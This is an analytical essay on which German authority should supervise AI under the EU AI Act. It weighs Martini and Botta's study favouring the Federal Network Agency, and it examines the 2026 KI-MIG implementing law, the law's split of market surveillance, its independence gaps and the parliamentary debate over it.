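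Martini and Botta can imagine TÜV and Dekra, another large German inspection company, as outside assessment bodies but not as supervisory authorities. They accept that administrative helpers and entrusted private bodies may support official supervision, but they rule out handing it over completely because high-risk systems can seriously affect fundamental rights. In 2019 Martini worried mainly about the trade secrets of the inspected firms, so the emphasis has moved towards the people the software affects.

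Their limit applies to supervision, not to the assessment before sale, which the Act leaves largely to private parties. Software that rates the creditworthiness of individuals is a stand-alone high-risk system, so its provider can approve it without an outside check. If the score treats people from Neukölln unfairly, nobody independent may test it until the authority decides to investigate.

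## A new agency, the data protection commissioner or the Federal Network Agency

In early 2024 Germany had not yet decided which authority would conduct such investigations. Some other member states had begun to set up their supervision before the AI Act was final. Spain founded a new agency, and France added an AI department to its data protection authority. Martini and Botta consider both options for Germany and compare four existing federal authorities.

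### Founding a new agency

A new agency could have been autonomous from the start, and the legislature could have clearly separated its work from that of the data protection authorities. EU law did not rule out such an agency, and the constitution did not rule it out for the supervision of private firms.

Martini and Botta still advise against creating a new agency. It would first have to work out its procedures and its dealings with firms, the public and other authorities. In the worst case, it would be occupied mainly with organising itself just as the Act began to apply. It would have to recruit scarce specialists without an established organisation to build on. It might also cost taxpayers more, and the existing authorities would have one more body to coordinate with.

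Most of these drawbacks would fade after a few years, and a new agency would keep its clear remit. It would still have to coordinate with other authorities, but so would an existing authority that took on the task. Martini and Botta also expect any AI supervisor to need additional staff, so their argument is mainly about speed.

### How independent the authority has to be

Under German administrative law, a ministry may supervise an authority in three ways, by checking whether the authority's decisions are lawful, whether they are sensible, and whether its staff do their duty. A completely independent authority is exempt from all three kinds of supervision.

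The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the national coordinators that oversee online platforms to be completely independent, but the AI Act mentions complete independence only in its recitals, for the supervision of biometric systems, especially in law enforcement.

Martini and Botta nevertheless conclude that all national AI authorities must be completely independent. The EU Court of Justice has ruled several times that "independence" normally means freedom from any instruction or outside influence, even when the law does not add the word "complete". Those rulings did not concern data protection, so the special status of data protection authorities cannot explain them. The drafting history also supports this conclusion. The European Commission's first draft required only objectivity and impartiality,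 and only of the notifying authorities, whereas the final text requires all national authorities to be independent.

Martini and Botta concede in a footnote that the opposite reading is defensible. The EU may have wanted AI supervisors to have less autonomy than data protection authorities, and a ministry could then perhaps still check that their decisions were lawful. Both warn against relying on that reading, because Germany would risk expensive infringement proceedings and might have to reorganise the authority afterwards.

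The warning is sensible, but it concerns the consequences of misreading the Act and does not show what the Act means. The strict reading also weakens democratic control. Under the German constitution, voters control the administration through parliament and the ministries, but no minister could instruct this authority. Martini and Botta accept this exception to ministerial control because EU law takes precedence where it strictly requires something, a justification that no longer holds if the Act requires less.

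### Four existing authorities

Martini and Botta rate the candidates on five criteria:

| Criterion | Cartel Office | BSI | BfDI | Federal Network Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Experience in promoting innovation | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Already works across sectors | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Experience with product safety | No | Yes | No | Yes |
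| Experience as a notifying authority | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Cartel Office already deals with the whole economy, and its case against Meta showed that it can handle data protection law. But it mainly works to stop misconduct and has no tasks in product safety. Martini and Botta's decisive objection is that the economics ministry supervises it. The ministry may not tell the office's decision divisions how to conduct individual cases, but the office is still not completely independent.

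The BSI, the federal office for information security, had said openly that it wanted the task. It has had a competence centre for AI since 2019 and knows product safety and market surveillance. However, cybersecurity is only a small part of what the Act requires of high-risk systems. The interior ministry supervises the BSI, and critics see a conflict between the ministry's interest in national security and the BSI's duty to make software secure. Martini and Botta think giving the BSI the task would breach EU law as long as the ministry supervises it.

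Even if independence is understood in the weaker sense, the Cartel Office would have little relevant experience. The BSI would remain a possible candidate, though its expertise is narrow.

### The case for the data protection commissioner

The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) argued in its annual report for 2023 that the data protection authorities should supervise AI. Martini and Botta find much to support this. The commissioner is already completely independent, so Germany would not need to reform the office first. AI is essentially data processing, and almost any system that processes personal data already falls under data protection supervision, so the commissioner has to deal with AI in any case.

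The data protection commissioner both advises and supervises, which suits the AI Act because the Act provides for both. Martini and Botta think that supervising AI could strengthen the commissioner's advisory role if the office had enough money. A German data protection authority would also have a natural partner at EU level, since the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the AI systems of the EU's own institutions. The Act makes clear, however, that member states need not copy this arrangement.

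The federation could have put the commissioner in charge of AI at all private firms and left the public bodies of the Länder to their own commissioners. Martini and Botta see two problems with this.

The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) has only a limited remit in data protection. If the BfDI supervised AI, a lender in Frankfurt would answer to it under the AI Act but to the Hessian commissioner under the GDPR. The proposal would then largely lose its main attraction, a single authority for AI and data protection.

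This is correct, but the same lender would also answer to two authorities if the Federal Network Agency supervised AI, so the objection removes an advantage of the BfDI but is no reason to prefer the agency. For telecommunications firms and federal bodies, the BfDI would have been the single authority for both laws. The federation could have extended this to all private firms by moving their data protection supervision to the BfDI, an option Martini acknowledged in 2019. Martini and Botta note that the federal data protection reform under way in 2024 did not include this change.

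The other problem is a possible conflict of interest. EU law requires data protection authorities to protect a fundamental right, and the AI Act would also require them to promote innovation. If a start-up wanted to test a diagnostic system on patient records in a regulatory sandbox, the authority would have to both help the firm and protect the patients. Martini and Botta add that the German data protection authorities have a reputation for slowing innovation, though they cite only Bitkom, a digital industry association.

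Any authority under the AI Act would face this conflict, but which aim is likely to prevail depends on the authority. Martini and Botta like that the Network Agency is not committed to one particular fundamental right, since this lets it set other priorities. Someone who worries mainly about discrimination and surveillance could see this as a reason to prefer the BfDI.

### Why the study prefers the Network Agency

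The Federal Network Agency already monitors the market for radio equipment and checks products for electromagnetic interference. It is also the notifying authority in both fields. It has some experience with innovation, for example through special tenders for renewable energy. In 2024 the government was about to make it Germany's coordinator under the Digital Services Act, a role that requires complete independence. One part of the agency therefore had to become free of ministerial control anyway, and Martini and Botta conclude that the agency would need no major restructuring.

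They recommend the agency on the assumption that Germany wants to treat AI supervision as product and economic regulation, separate from data protection. They also consider it essential to make the agency more independent. In AI matters, it would have to stand outside the ministry's hierarchy, take no instructions and have sole authority over its personnel. They suggest that the legislature consider making the whole agency independent later.

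The table alone does not support this choice. The BfDI and the Network Agency have the same rating on three of the five criteria, while the BfDI is ahead on independence and the Network Agency on product safety. If a "yes" counts as one point and a "partly" as half a point, the Network Agency scores 3.5 and the BfDI 3. But this calculation gives independence the same weight as the other criteria, whereas Martini and Botta treat it as a legal requirement, which only the BfDI fully met in 2024.

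They keep the Network Agency in the comparison because they expect it to become more independent, and they drop the Cartel Office and the BSI because neither is independent yet. The treatment differs because EU law was already forcing a change at the Network Agency, while the interior ministry was still working on a plan for a more independent BSI and the outcome was unclear.

The choice of criteria also affects the result. The AI Act requires staff who understand data and fundamental rights, and the table covers neither. Adding a row for fundamental rights would probably put the BfDI level or ahead. The result depends on the assumption that AI supervision is mainly product regulation.

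### Who supervises what under the KI-MIG

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and Germany was almost a year late. According to *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the Bundestag passed the implementing law on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July.

The final text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Network Agency the market surveillance authority wherever the act does not name another. The agency is also the central contact, receives complaints and must run at least one regulatory sandbox. The exceptions are extensive:

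| AI system or user | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| AI in products that already have a supervisor under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | The existing federal or Länder authority |
| AI directly connected with the regulated business of a financial firm | Usually BaFin |
| AI of Länder and local public bodies | Authorities that each Land chooses |
| AI that media providers use for journalism or advertising | Authorities under Land law |
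| High-risk AI for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections, outside Länder bodies | An independent chamber at the Network Agency |

Like the study, the KI-MIG relies on the Network Agency rather than a new authority or the BfDI. This does not prove that the study influenced the legislature. The hiring tool discussed earlier would have the supervisors Martini and Botta envisaged, both at the Frankfurt firm and at the Hessian ministry.

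The act, however, keeps the old structure for products, including the Länder trade inspectorates that Martini and Botta wanted to avoid. It also divides the notifying authority's work among existing bodies, with the BSI temporarily responsible for biometric systems. The study had recommended one authority for both notification and market surveillance.

Three authorities could examine the same credit score, as in 2019. If a Frankfurt bank uses a score to decide on loans, BaFin supervises the system under the AI Act and the Hessian data protection commissioner supervises the bank's data processing. The Federal Network Agency would probably supervise the credit agency that sells the score, because the act does not list credit agencies among the firms BaFin supervises.

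Much of the work would also remain with the Länder, as the expected costs show. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), a federal council that checks estimates of what new laws will cost, reported yearly costs of about €15.9 million for the federation and €33.1 million for the Länder, or two thirds of the total. The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder governments, complained of duplicate structures in an opinion printed by the Deutscher Bundestag. It wanted the federation to use an option in the AI Act to depart from the existing product authorities. Hamburg criticized the ministry's first draft on similar grounds. It also reported that the federal government had considered a central authority based on a treaty with the Länder but dropped the idea for lack of time.

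### The coordination centre

The KI-MIG sets up a coordination and competence centre at the Network Agency. Part of the centre's work resembles that of the support unit Martini proposed in 2019. Other authorities can ask it for expertise in complex cases but keep the power to decide. It also promotes uniform answers to legal questions that concern all of them, provides training and recommends how to test systems. It can set up a joint committee of federal and Länder authorities. But the centre cannot bind anyone, and it belongs to an authority that decides its own cases, whereas Martini's unit was primarily meant to serve other authorities.

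The act also contains two tools that Martini suggested in 2019. Supervisors may use private administrative helpers for technical work, and they may run some checks remotely through programming interfaces. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, this applies to all the market surveillance authorities, so BaFin or a Land authority can test a system this way too.

### Independence in the new act

The KI-MIG guarantees complete independence to the chamber for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections. The chamber consists of the Network Agency's president and vice-presidents. It takes no instructions, reports to the Bundestag every year and has sole authority over agency staff while they work for it. The act contains no comparable guarantee for the rest of the agency or for the other market surveillance authorities.

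Botta criticised this arrangement at a Bundestag committee hearing on the bill in March 2026, speaking for himself, not for Martini. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Botta (2026) welcomes the choice of the Network Agency but sees a serious risk that the EU Court of Justice will find the German structure unlawful. He cites the AI Act commentary that Martini edits with Wendehorst, but other contributors wrote the passages on supervision that he relies on, so they do not show what Martini thinks of the KI-MIG.

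Botta thinks the chamber itself violates EU law. For these sensitive fields, the AI Act requires either a data protection authority or another authority under the same conditions. He doubts that the chamber is a separate authority at all, because the agency's leaders run it with the agency's resources. Even if it were, the bill did not ensure that its members knew data protection law and gave it no budget of its own. He would prefer to leave these fields to the data protection authorities, which are already independent and know them better. The final act does not require such expertise or provide a separate budget, so these objections still apply.

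On market surveillance in general, Botta is more cautious than the 2024 study. He notes that legal scholars disagree about whether the Act requires complete independence. He opposes making every German market surveillance authority completely independent, because this would conflict with democratic control, and wants the EU to clarify the Act instead. The change is understandable, because freeing one federal authority from ministerial control is a limited exception, while the KI-MIG involves many authorities, down to district level.

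One provision conflicts especially clearly with the study's standard. If the Network Agency suspects that a federal tax authority's AI system breaches the Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers. The agency can set a deadline, but if the two do not agree in time, the case goes to the ministry under the law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt. The ministry would then decide whether to act against its own administration, which is hard to reconcile with even a weak idea of independence.

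Public bodies also pay no fines under the KI-MIG. Botta argues that EU law lets member states decide how to fine them, but not whether to. He finds the exemption particularly troubling because authorities use some of the riskiest systems, for instance in policing and welfare.

### The dispute over data protection and coordination

Ten experts took part in the hearing on 23 March 2026, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). They included the heads of the Network Agency, the BSI and the BfDI, and representatives of the consumer federation vzbv, two industry associations and AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions. The report does not recount what they said but refers to a video recording.

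In a written statement (*Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*, 2026), the federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, objected to the government's reasons for passing over the data protection authorities. The government had said in the bill that they focused on fundamental rights and had no experience with product regulation. She called this a problematic generalisation and argued that protecting fundamental rights is part of trustworthy AI. She also pointed to her office's sandbox, ReguLab. The sandbox weakens the claim that data protection authorities cannot support innovation, although she does not say how many firms have used it. It does less to answer the point about product safety, where Martini and Botta also saw a gap.

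The BfDI wanted data protection authorities to write binding guidelines that market surveillance authorities would follow when a case raised data protection questions. In complex cases, the market surveillance authority would have to obtain the data protection authority's assessment and take it into account. She based this on the Court of Justice's Meta judgment, which requires other authorities that examine data protection law to cooperate loyally with data protection authorities. She did not use the statement to ask for general AI supervision.

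Botta saw a related problem, that nobody can make a binding decision when two authorities disagree about a system. He suggested a procedure like the GDPR's consistency mechanism, which settles disputes between national data protection authorities. The final act requires market surveillance authorities to involve data protection authorities where the latter's remit is affected, but it contains neither binding guidelines nor a way to resolve disputes. If the Network Agency accepted a hiring tool and the Hessian commissioner objected to how a firm used it, the two would have to agree or leave the matter to the courts.

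Industry also wanted more unified supervision. KI Bundesverband (2026), the association of German AI firms, welcomed the central contact at the Network Agency in its statement on the ministry's draft. KI Bundesverband's later circular, *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), asked for one coordinated contact that also covered the Länder, and for binding guidelines for all supervisors. Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) also pointed to the complex structure of authorities and their widely distributed responsibilities. The chambers of commerce had a different priority, and DIHK (2026) proposed a clause telling supervisors to use their discretion, as far as possible, to promote innovation. The clause, which is not in the final act, would have extended to every supervisor the conflict of aims that Martini and Botta feared at the BfDI.

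After the hearing, the governing parties added the joint committee of federal and Länder authorities and gave the coordination centre a more active role. They did not change the chamber's composition or the exemption from fines. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, the Greens voted against the bill in committee and called for a genuinely independent chamber. The Left abstained, partly because the agency's leaders would also run the chamber.

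### First changes and the start of supervision

The EU was amending the AI Act while the Bundestag debated the KI-MIG. The Bundestag expected the amendments to be final before 2 August 2026 and adapted the bill to them in advance. The amendments would move machinery to a part of the Act where the separate EU machinery regulation governs safety requirements for AI. The authorities that supervise machines would apply that regulation, but they could still ask the coordination centre for help. The amendments would also let firms test AI in more kinds of products under real conditions outside a sandbox.

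The Network Agency began its new role on 29 July 2026. It had already been running a service desk with an online tool that helps firms estimate how risky their systems are under the Act. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes the German system as a "hybrid approach", in which the authority with the most relevant expertise supervises each system. The agency announced that the Länder may delegate their supervision of AI systems to it. If many do, supervision could become more centralised than the KI-MIG requires. The federal government must evaluate the structure by the end of January 2028 and again by July 2029.
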